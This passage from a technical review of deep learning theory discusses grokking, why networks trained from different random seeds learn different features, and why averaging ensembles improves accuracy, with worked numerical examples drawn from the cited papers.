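*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed a simpler explanation. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size is in an intermediate range. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits the data first and generalises once its weights have shrunk into that range. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

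Lyu and colleagues object that in many ReLU networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change which class gets the highest output. Size alone therefore can't determine which classifiers such a network can represent. Kumar and colleagues found a counterexample, a network that grokked modular addition without weight decay while its weights *grew*. They also made grokking disappear on images of handwritten digits by changing only the output scale, with the same initial weights. Large initial weights probably matter because they keep the features nearly fixed. Even so, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

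Weight decay is therefore one way to end fixed-feature training, but not the only one. In a transformer that grokked, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by raising the weight decay from 1 to 5, then brought it back by raising the output multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes training as converging quickly to the fixed-feature solution, then drifting slowly towards one with learned features. In its account, weight decay triggers or accelerates the drift.

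Without weight decay, the drift can be extremely slow. When Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay from their modular addition experiment, test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% between times 10^100 and 10^10,000. They could simulate this only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell.

### Circuits that form before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a one-layer transformer that grokked addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of all pairs of numbers. The trained network added numbers by treating them as angles, using waves of five frequencies. Removing any one of the five from its output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

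Nanda and colleagues then measured how well the network did throughout training with only these frequencies, and how well it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the answers without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. The circuit that generalises had therefore formed well before test accuracy jumped.

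As in the fixed-feature account, memorisation comes first and new features produce the later success. Kumar and colleagues also nearly eliminated the delay in this kind of transformer by reducing its output scale. But if grokking always began with fixed-feature training, the linearised network should match the real one for much of the delay. In the transformer, the two networks' losses diverged early. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a transition from fixed to learned features is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

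The accounts also differ on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues argue that it drives the change from memorisation to the circuit because the circuit fits the data with smaller weights. Their account predicts that networks will not grok without some form of regularisation, and theirs did not. This does not hold in general, because Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without regularisation. Power and colleagues' division run also grokked without weight decay, although its adaptive optimiser may have had a similar effect.

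The circuit analysis gives much more detail about which features form and when, but identifying the five frequencies required the finished network. Nanda and colleagues note that they cannot yet predict when a jump will happen.

A late rise in test accuracy doesn't prove that features have changed. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed. The rise can also be sudden partly because of how accuracy is measured. If an answer counts as correct once its error is below some threshold, a smooth fall in error can produce a jump in accuracy.

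### A bound for a broader class of networks

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, derived a condition for delayed generalisation that doesn't depend on a particular task. It applies to a broad class of networks trained with the squared loss and weight decay. They divide the input space into cells, one around each training input x_i. If x is a new input in that cell and g(x) is its correct answer, the error is

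f(x) − g(x) = [f(x) − f(x_i)] + [f(x_i) − y_i] + [y_i − g(x)].

The brackets measure, from left to right, how much the output varies within the cell, how badly the network fits the training example, and how poorly the training answer represents the cell. Squaring each bracket, averaging over all inputs and multiplying by three gives the prediction variation error, the optimisation error and the data error. The expected squared error, or population error, is at most their sum.

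Suppose g(x) = x and the training example is x_i = 0.5 with y_i = 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 at x_i fits the example, but if it outputs 1.4 at x = 0.6, it is wrong there by 0.8. The brackets are then 0.9 (prediction variation error), 0 (optimisation error) and −0.1 (data error). If further training lowers the output at 0.6 to 0.58, the first bracket falls to 0.08, the other two stay the same, and the network is wrong by only 0.02. Grokking occurs when the optimisation error vanishes long before the prediction variation error has shrunk, while the data error stays constant.

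Wang and colleagues proved that, with learning rate η, weight decay shrinks a bound on each layer's variation by a factor of 1 − cηλ per step, where c depends on the layer. This continues down to a floor F, which is low if three quantities are small: the gradient of the training loss, the training loss plus the weight penalty, and the layers' departure from a simple scaling rule. Suppose the training loss is already low and a layer's variation is V. The variation is certain to fall to a fraction q of V if

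- F is less than qV, and
- the weights stay close to solutions with zero training loss for at least about ln(V/(qV − F))/(cηλ) steps.

With V = 1, q = 0.1, F = 0.05, c = 10, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, that takes about 30,000 steps. If F stays the same, halving the weight decay doubles the time, much as in Lyu and colleagues' theory.

The condition shows how a late improvement can happen, but not that the test error must be high beforehand or fall suddenly. Less variation also doesn't always mean less error. In the example, the imperfect network varies by 0.08 between the two inputs, but a perfect one would vary by 0.1. The theorem assumes that inputs come from a continuous distribution, so it doesn't cover the tables of symbols on which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. Wang and colleagues present their results as qualitative mechanisms rather than predictions for a given task.

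### Would language models show the same delay?

The effect of dataset size suggests that a delay is more plausible when developers train repeatedly on a small dataset than when they make a single pass through a huge body of text. In a single pass, nearly every batch is new, so the training loss already measures performance on new text. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited data. If fine-tuning starts close to the fixed-feature regime, a long run on few examples would combine several of the conditions that produce grokking in small networks.

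Experiments on small networks only weakly support the inference that a language model trained in the ordinary way would acquire a skill long after fitting the relevant examples. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had a single layer and learned only modular addition. Liu and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but they induced the delay in generalisation by using unusually large initial weights.

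## Why do networks trained on the same data learn different features?

Training the same architecture on the same data with different random seeds usually produces networks of almost equal accuracy. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning* reports that ten such networks averaged 81.51% on the CIFAR-100 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Each network misclassified about 1,850 of the 10,000 images. Averaging their outputs improves accuracy, which shows that they did not all misclassify the same images.

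According to Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory (published in 2020 and presented at ICLR in 2023), a network learns only some of the features that would each be enough to classify an image, and its random initial weights determine which ones.

### How chance picks the feature

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the theory with two classes that have two features each. We can think of them as cars, with wheels and headlights, and cats, with eyes and ears. Of every 1,000 training images, 500 show cars. Of these, 400 have both car features, 50 have only wheels and 50 have only headlights. The cat images are split the same way. The 80% of images with both features of their class are called multi-view data, and the other 20% single-view data. Each image also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of the strength, as when a headlight looks a little like an eye.

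Before training, the neurons respond weakly and unequally to these features. Suppose one neuron's weights have an overlap (inner product) of 0.12 with the wheel feature, and another's have an overlap of 0.10 with the headlight feature. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU, which for small positive inputs z behaves like z⁴/4. Its slope is z³, so each overlap initially grows at a rate proportional to its cube. The search for a hidden direction follows the same law when the information exponent is 4. By the time the wheel overlap reaches 1, the headlight overlap has grown only to 0.18. Each feature's contribution to the output depends on the fourth power of its overlap, so the headlight contributes about a thousandth as much as the wheel.

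The network now recognises 450 of the 500 car images by their wheels. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong classes. That probability is 50% at the start, but only 0.7% once the output for the correct class is ahead by 5. The network could have learned about headlights from the 400 images with both features, but these images now contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

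Only the 50 car images without wheels still have a large gradient. According to the theory, they are too few to make the network learn the headlight feature. Instead, the network fits them using their noise, the random details that distinguish each image from all the others. This brings training accuracy to 100%, but a new image has different noise, so the network cannot recognise a new car that shows only headlights. It also fails on cats that show only the cat feature it missed, so its test accuracy is 90%.

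With another seed, the headlight feature might start ahead. If each feature is learned half the time, two networks have only a one in four chance of learning the same pair of features, even though both reach 90% accuracy.

### The theorem for a single network

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a large number of classes, k. Each image consists of k² patches. Each class has two features, and all features are represented by mutually orthogonal directions. In a multi-view image, both features of the correct class have a strength of at least 1, while any features of other classes have a strength of at most 0.4. In a single-view image, one of the correct class's features is much weaker. Every patch also contains random noise and small amounts of irrelevant features.

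The network has m neurons for each class i and applies them to every patch x_p:

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p σ(w_{i,r}·x_p), with r = 1, …, m,

where σ is the smoothed ReLU. The activation function matters because the small irrelevant features add up. With k = 100 and the parameters in the main text of the paper, each can have a strength of 0.001 in each of 10,000 patches, for a total of 10. A linear classifier would add all of this to a signal of about 1. Taking the fourth power first reduces the total to less than 10⁻⁸.

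Let μ be the share of single-view images. After enough steps of gradient descent on the whole training set, with a small learning rate and random initial weights, the network almost certainly

- classifies every training example correctly, and
- misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new examples.

The error is close to μ/2 because the network learns exactly one of the two features for nearly every class, and half of the single-view images show mainly the other one. This also explains why networks with different features can have almost the same accuracy.

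The initial weights can decide which feature wins even if the two aren't equally strong. In the car example, if headlights were 5% stronger than wheels in every image, the wheel feature would still win from the same initial weights. If they were 10% stronger, the headlight feature would narrowly win. The initial weights can therefore overcome a difference in strength only if it is small enough.

The theorem requires m to be between some power of log k and k. It also requires single-view images to become rare as k grows, so the 20% example illustrates the mechanism but isn't covered by the theorem. The training set contains about k^1.2 single-view images. For k = 100 that is about 250, or two or three per class, which is too few for the network to learn the missing feature from them.

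Some of the proof's conditions would require k to be far larger than it is in practice. For simplicity, Allen-Zhu and Li give the weaker feature of a single-view image a strength of about k^−0.01, which equals 0.1 only when k is 10^100. Their appendix allows a wider range of parameters, but the proof is still better evidence that the mechanism can occur than that it does occur in a particular image network.

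### Evidence from real image networks

According to the theory, images contain redundant features, and real networks each learn only some of them. To test for redundancy, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-100 and froze its early layers. These layers turn each image into 32 channels, grids of numbers that each record a different pattern. They then trained eight new sets of later layers on all 32 channels. In a second version, they gave each set a different four channels. In a third, they averaged the channels in groups of eight and gave every set the same four averages.

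| Input to the later layers | Single network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 channels | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| A different four channels for each network | 70.8% | 78.8% |
| The same four averages for all networks | 71.6% | 76.3% |

Four of the 32 channels are enough for 70.8% accuracy, so much of the information in the channels is redundant. But different channels also contain different useful information. The ensemble loses only 1.5 points when each network receives a separate eighth of the channels, because together the eight networks still receive all of them. It loses 4 points when they all receive the same averages, even though the individual networks do slightly better than with separate channels.

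This supports the claim about images more than the claim about networks. The researchers forced the eight networks to use different features by giving them different inputs. A network that receives all 32 channels might still learn most of the useful features. Allen-Zhu and Li provide more direct evidence. They mapped the regions that ten ResNet-34 networks relied on to classify pictures of cars. Networks with different seeds relied on different parts of the same car, but the maps cover only a few images.

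### Do images with more features get more confident answers?

If the theory is right, images with more of their class's features should be easier to classify. Suppose a class has two features and each network learns one of them at random. Every network could then classify an image that has both features, but only about half could classify an image that has just one. Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 and found that images with more features were harder to classify.

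The interaction tensor is a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that covers 20 ResNet-18 networks, 10,000 test images and 680 features extracted from the networks' last layers, so it has 136 million entries. An entry is 1 if the network has learned the feature and the image contains it. This is judged by whether the feature is strongly active in that network for that image, meaning that its value is above a threshold that only the top tenth of all values exceed.

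Images that the ensemble classified confidently tended to contain fewer features. The images with the fewest features looked much alike, while those with the most included unusual objects and rare viewpoints. In the multi-view theory, by contrast, an image taken from an unusual viewpoint has fewer features because some are hidden.

The table also showed that a few features are very common and most are rare, and that more networks learn the features that appear in more images. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed a different model, in which easy images contain a few common features, hard images contain many rare ones, and a network learns features with a probability proportional to how common they are. For example, if a class has 20 common features and 180 rare ones, and each network learns 7 common and 3 rare ones, two networks share on average 2.45 common features but only 0.05 rare ones.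 A network has learned at least one feature of an easy image with five common features 92% of the time, but at least one feature of a hard image with ten rare features only 16% of the time.

In Jiang and colleagues' model, networks differ mainly in their rare features, while in Allen-Zhu and Li's they can differ in features that nearly every image contains. The models are compatible, since networks could favour common features over rare ones and learn one of two equally common features by chance. But Jiang and colleagues' model doesn't explain how training selects the features. They also trained each network on a different random subset of 45,000 of the 50,000 training images. Any two subsets share about 90% of their images, so some of the differences between networks may come from the data rather than the seed.

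Pairs of networks that shared more features tended to make more of the same mistakes, and every pair shared at least 35% of its mistakes. This overlap is consistent with the multi-view theory, which predicts that networks share about half of their mistakes. If one network misclassifies a car because it learned to detect only wheels, a second network has an even chance of having learned only wheels too.

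Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, built the same kind of table for CIFAR-100, mainly to study distillation. They found that images the networks classified confidently contained more features, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 trend. They suggest that a single feature can identify a car among ten broad classes, but that telling a beaver from an otter takes several. This explanation also differs from the multi-view theory, in which any one feature is enough.

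Neither result tests the theory directly. The table counts every strongly active feature, including those that support a wrong class. An image of a car against an odd background might activate many features without containing more car features than usual. A better test would count only the features that support the correct class.

### Do networks converge on the same representation?

Other evidence suggests that separately trained networks learn much the same features. Simon and colleagues review studies that found similar internal representations across seeds, widths and architectures, and in some cases individual neurons that matched between networks. They add that the extent of this similarity is not fully known and depends on how researchers measure it.

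Two networks can have similar representations and still learn different features. In the car example, wheels and headlights appear together in 400 of 1,000 images, each appears alone in 50, and neither appears in the other 500 (ignoring the faint traces). The correlation between a wheel detector and a headlight detector is 0.80. A measure that compares how two networks respond across many images would rate these detectors as very similar, even though they disagree on the 100 images that contain only one of the two parts, where the choice of feature matters.

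In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths under μP, the scaling that lets features evolve in wide networks, mostly without repeating data. They compared the networks' predictions on individual examples as well as their representations. On CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million images, ResNets with at least 128 channels per layer had nearly the same outputs on each test image and nearly the same feature kernels. Harder tasks required wider networks, about 512 channels for ImageNet and about 4,000 for a language task, and narrower networks diverged from the wider ones as training went on. The variance due to the seed fell in inverse proportion to width.

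Parts of this result fit the multi-view mechanism. When every batch is new, a network cannot eliminate its errors on headlight-only cars by memorising the noise in images it has already seen. The gradient from these errors can eventually lead it to learn the headlight feature. A very wide network also has so many neurons that some start close to each feature, so the features it learns depend less on its random initialisation.

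Wider networks seem to differ less, even when they train on the same data repeatedly. Vyas and colleagues trained networks with many passes over 200,000 images. As the networks became wider, the differences due to seed and width shrank towards zero on the test images, but not on the training images. This reduction can be slow. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks repeatedly on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, and averaging ten networks removed 20% of the errors for ResNet-28-2 and 17% for ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide.

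The boldest claim that networks converge is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow and see more data, they approach a common representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, they listed the ten pictures that an image model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average fraction of listed pictures whose captions are in the other list. More capable language models had higher scores.

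Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later narrowed the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which captions went with which pictures and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

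One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in another. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

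*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. When the set grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the agreement score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, both models might pick the only other car as a car's neighbour. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between models of the same kind, such as two image models, stayed stable as the set grew.

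*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disagrees with Gröger and colleagues about the scale at which representations converge. It finds that the relations between inputs converge across the whole representation as well as among neighbours, but that the convergence is weaker when the measure requires closer agreement on distances. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), agreement also depends on the stage of processing. The CKA between different language models was 0.875 before they reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards.

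These studies compare different models, mostly image models with language models, so they provide little evidence about how much the random seed matters. They do show that networks can organise their inputs in broadly similar ways and still differ in detail, which is all the multi-view theory requires.

### How much does the seed matter in language models?

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five existing versions of each of its Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million weights. The versions were trained with different seeds, which set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many points in training, the paper calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the versions' predictions for the next token, which is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ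 more.

Until about step 16, all the versions gave nearly equal probability to every token. By step 256, their predictions had become much more similar, as all of them learned how common each token is. The predictions then diverged until about step 2,000 as the versions began to use context, although every version kept getting better at predicting text. After that, versions of the larger models slowly converged again, while versions of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

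Changing the seed affected predictions most for rare tokens and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Predictions agreed much more closely for common tokens and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare tokens, the versions disagreed more after training than before. This resembles Jiang and colleagues' finding that most networks learn the common features and few learn any given rare one. However, Fehlauer and colleagues compared predictions, not internal features, and two versions could make the same prediction using different features.

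Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison may exaggerate the differences for the largest model because its five seeds include seed 3. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the 410-million-weight versions with seeds 3 and 4 had sudden jumps in loss during training and ended much further from the other versions than those were from one another.

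*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained with different seeds. Its maps of how the models respond to different kinds of token have very similar overall shapes. A structure that the paper calls the spacing fin appeared in all four models but developed differently, with a group of tokens breaking away from the main body of the map during training in only two of them.

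## Why does averaging several networks improve accuracy?

Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes, and networks trained from different random seeds do. Researchers disagree about why averaging these networks improves accuracy. One explanation is that each network lacks some useful features, and the ensemble combines those that its members learned separately. Another is that the differences are random errors that partly cancel. The dispute matters in practice because an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much compute to train and run as a single network. If averaging only cancels random errors, one larger network might do as well with the same compute.

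### Combining features that single networks miss

Allen-Zhu and Li proved their ensemble theorem for the same multi-view data as their single-network theorem. A single network misclassifies about half of the single-view images, which make up a share μ of the data. An average of several independently trained networks almost certainly misclassifies at most 0.01μ of all new images, and the formal version of the theorem lowers this to 0.001μ. The number of networks needed grows only as a power of log k, where k is the number of classes.

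A few networks are enough if each is equally likely to learn either of a class's two features. All L networks then miss a given feature with probability 1/2^L, so the expected error is about μ/2^L. In the example of cars and cats, μ was 20%, so one network misclassifies 10% of new images, two misclassify 5%, five 0.6% and ten 0.02%. But if the seeds led networks to learn the same feature of each class nine times out of ten, ten networks would still misclassify about 0.17μ of new images, because all ten would often miss the other feature.

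The average of several networks' scores can be right even when most of the networks are wrong. Suppose three of ten networks detect headlights, and a photograph shows the front of a car, with no wheels visible and something that faintly resembles a cat's eye. The three networks give "car" a score of 1. The other seven can respond only to the resemblance, so they give "cat" a score of at most 0.1. The average is 0.3 for "car" and at most 0.1 for "cat", so the ensemble is right, although a majority vote could have chosen "cat".

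### Averaging ten networks or training them as one

If an ensemble works only because it has more weights, training its members together should work at least as well. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding the outputs of ten networks and training the sum as a single model, and they did the same with linearised networks. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Model | Single network | Average of ten | Trained as a sum |
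|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% (sum of four) |
| Linearised ResNet-10-4 | 31.9% (best of ten) | 38.3% | 41.5% |

The sum can represent everything the average can, since dividing the scores by ten doesn't change which class scores highest. The difference must therefore come from training. In the linearised case, each seed gives a different set of fixed features. When the networks are trained separately and then averaged, the coefficients for each set are fitted on their own. Joint training fits all the coefficients together and makes better use of the features.

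When networks learn their features, training them jointly makes them learn fewer features overall than training them separately. Once one network in the sum detects wheels, cars with visible wheels contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the other networks get little training signal for detecting headlights. When the networks train separately, each is trained on its own errors, so some learn to detect wheels and others learn to detect headlights.

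This explains why the sum of ordinary networks doesn't benefit from its extra weights, but not why the sum of ten ResNet-28-2 networks is three points worse than one of them. Allen-Zhu and Li also conclude that the ensemble's advantage comes from something other than a larger model, but one larger model in their results matches the ensemble. ResNet-34-2 is twice as wide as ResNet-34 and has about four times as many weights. A single ResNet-34-2 reaches 77.0%, while the average of ten ResNet-34 networks reaches 76.9%. Summing parallel networks is evidently a poor way to use extra weights. However, averaging improves the wider networks too.

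The theory also predicts that averaging won't help on data without redundant features. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on inputs drawn from normal distributions or mixtures of them, with labels from another network. The ensemble usually scored about the same as a single network or slightly lower. With labels from a three-layer network, for example, accuracy was 68.9% for a single network and 69.0% for the ensemble. Averaging networks trained from different seeds therefore improves accuracy only if the data contain features that some of the networks learn and others miss.

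### Cancelling random errors

The statistical account starts from the squared error. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and networks with different seeds answer 11 or 13 with equal probability. Each network's error is then 1 or 3, so the average squared error of one network, C_self, is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The average product of two different networks' errors, C_cross, is the square of the average error, 2² = 4, because the seeds are independent.

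The squared error of an average of E answers is the sum of E² products of errors, divided by E². Of these products, E pair a network with itself and E(E − 1) pair two different networks. The expected loss is therefore

L = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E.

The difference C_self − C_cross is the variance between networks, which is 1 here. A single network has a loss of 5, an average of four has 4.25, and a very large ensemble approaches 4. The large ensemble predicts 12, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share.

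The formula holds regardless of why the networks differ, so it doesn't contradict the multi-view theory. Suppose an image shows a car with only its headlights visible, and half the networks give "car" the correct score of 1 while the rest give it 0 because they haven't learned the headlight feature. Then C_self is 0.5 and C_cross is 0.25, so averaging ten networks lowers the expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.275. The chance of misclassifying the image falls much further, from 50% to about 0.1%, because the average score for "car" only has to exceed the score for "cat".

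Allen-Zhu and Li argue that lower variance alone does not explain why averaging networks improves accuracy. For example, if untrained networks assign the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, their average cross-entropy loss is 1.20. Averaging many of them gives each class a probability of about 0.5, which lowers the loss to 0.69, but the ensemble still picks the correct class only about half the time. In their experiments on Gaussian-like data, averaging also reduced variance without raising accuracy.

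Accuracy also varies more between seeds on the Gaussian-like data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, than on CIFAR-100, where averaging helps. So compensating for a few badly trained networks is not the main reason averaging helps, although averaging could still cancel errors that differ between equally accurate networks.

The argument doesn't apply to a language model's loss, the cross-entropy of its next-token predictions. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact identity for averaged probabilities. The members' average loss equals the ensemble's loss plus a disagreement term, which is never negative. In the example, the members' average loss of 1.20 is the ensemble's loss of 0.69 plus a disagreement term of 0.51. Averaging logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities,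 also never gives a loss above the members' average. So a lower language-model loss doesn't show that the ensemble has combined different features.

### Why ensembles can benefit from longer training

When a network trains repeatedly on the same examples, its error on new data often falls and then rises. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) calculates how averaging changes the best time to stop training. Each model has N fixed random features and trains only the coefficients that combine them. The averaged models have different random features but the same P training examples. The main results assume that the answers contain no noise, the training steps are very small, and N = P.

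Late in training, C_cross settles towards a limit C_∞, while the variance grows in proportion to √τ, where τ is the training time. In one of the cases they analyse, the ensemble's loss is approximately

L ≈ C_∞ + J/√τ + H√τ/E,

with positive constants J and H. Longer training shrinks the second term and enlarges the third, and averaging reduces only the third. The best stopping time is τ = JE/H.

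If J = H = 1, for example, a single model should stop training at τ = 1, where its loss is 2 above C_∞. An ensemble of sixteen should stop at τ = 16, where its loss is 0.5 above C_∞. If it stopped at τ = 1 instead, its loss would be 1.06 above. Much of the benefit of a large ensemble therefore comes from training its members longer than would be best for each alone.

The stopping law depends on which features the correct answer uses. The k-th strongest feature has a variance proportional to k^−b, and its contribution to the answer has a variance proportional to k^−a. The stronger features therefore have larger coefficients if a is greater than b, and smaller ones if a is less than b. The table shows how to divide sixteen times as much compute between more members and longer training, with the data and the size of each member fixed.

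| | Best stopping time | Number of members | Training time per member | Loss above its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | Proportional to E | × 4 | × 4 | ÷ 2 |
| a = b | Proportional to E^(2/3) | × 5.3 | × 3.0 | ÷ 3.0 |
| a < b | Approaches a fixed time | × 16 | × 1 | ÷ 16 |

The laws rely on conditions that real networks don't meet. The theory assumes that the features never change, so it cannot describe networks that learn different ones. The variance keeps growing only when the number of features, N, equals the number of examples, P. At any other fixed ratio, it eventually stops growing.

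In the language models that Yang and colleagues trained, the best stopping time did come later for larger ensembles, but only as E^0.27. Four models should train for about 1.5 times as many passes as one, compared with 4 times when a > b and 2.5 times when a = b. Yang and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative and say that a quantitative theory would have to include feature learning and the optimiser.

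### Language models with limited text

Developers have more compute each year, but the supply of good text grows slowly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go if the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and fitted curves to estimate the lowest loss each method could reach. Losses are in nats per token, and a reduction of 0.09 nats means the model gives the correct token about 9% more probability, on geometric average.

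With standard settings, larger models eventually overfitted, and the best loss was 3.75. When weight decay, learning rate and number of passes were tuned for each size, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The largest models needed about thirty times the usual weight decay. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models had a limit of 3.34 as members were added, and three members were enough to beat 3.43. The ensemble's limit fell to 3.27 when each member trained for more passes and with less weight decay than would be best for a single model. When the size of the members also grew without bound, the estimated limit was 3.17.

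Kim and colleagues explain the result with the multi-view theory, suggesting that over-fitting the members may help them learn different views of the data. But Yang and colleagues' theory, in which features are fixed, also favours longer training for ensembles. We therefore can't tell from the result whether the members learned different features.

Another of their results fits the multi-view proof less well. Varying only the order of the data gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, as did varying only the initial weights. In the proof, every training step uses the whole training set, so data order has no effect. If members of a language-model ensemble do learn different features, the order of the examples must be able to affect which ones they learn.

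Averaging also improves accuracy. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model, on four billion tokens of mathematical text. One model trained this way averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. Averaging untrained networks lowers their loss but leaves their answers as guesses, so that effect cannot explain the gain in accuracy. The gain could still come from cancelling random errors on questions where the average prediction is right but a single model is often wrong.

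Yang and colleagues compared ensembles with single models of about the same total size, training both on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width. With other member sizes, ensembles of four beat a wider or deeper model by 0.12 to 0.20 nats. The part of the loss that averaging could remove fell roughly as 1/E, as in the variance formula. But they trained these models without weight decay. This may have put the wider model at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues found that large models need strong weight decay when text is scarce.

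In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by tuning weight decay and learning rate for each combination of model size, dataset size and number of passes. They then fitted a formula for the loss that subtracts a gain proportional to (1 − 1/M)^μ, where M is the number of networks in the ensemble and μ is a fitted exponent. If μ is 1, this matches the variance formula, and two networks achieve half of the possible gain.

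The formula gives a recommended split of a compute budget between larger models, more passes over the data and more ensemble members. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe with fixed settings and no ensembles reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 arithmetic operations. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same budget and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. With tuned settings but only one model, the measured loss eventually rose again as compute increased.

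Baron and colleagues estimate that an ensemble is a better choice than one larger or longer-trained model when the compute budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is 2.2 × 10^19 operations, enough to train a billion-parameter model for 37 passes over the data. Ten times as much text raises the threshold about eightyfold, so ensembles are worth training when compute is abundant relative to data.

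Several members of an ensemble can come from the same training run. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Eight independent models, trained for 32 passes each, together reached a loss of 3.048. Sixteen models trained for 16 passes each did worse. Using the same 256 passes in total, *q0* repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate in two training runs and saved a copy of the model each time the rate was low. A weighted average of these 128 copies reached a loss of 3.003. However, after an initial period, each copy also learned from the outputs of the one before it, so the improvement isn't due to averaging alone.

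### When does one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a single larger network closely reproduced an ensemble's gains. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4 on CIFAR-10, using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. On each image, the improvement in this score from averaging exactly equals the variance of the members' predictions. The ensemble and the larger network had nearly the same overall score, and they improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. Abe and colleagues also found no special advantage for ensembles on images from other sources.

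This makes it unlikely that the ensemble found something that a single network can't. The multi-view theory could still be right, because the larger network may have learned features that each smaller one missed. Abe and colleagues chose networks with similar performance rather than equal compute, so the result also doesn't show that a larger network is as efficient as an ensemble.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies models whose features are random and stay fixed during training. It proves that when these models have more features than training examples and no penalty on the coefficients, an infinite ensemble of them makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. When the number of features is finite, an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features have nearly the same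 error. Small neural networks trained on 12,000 examples of house prices showed a similar pattern.

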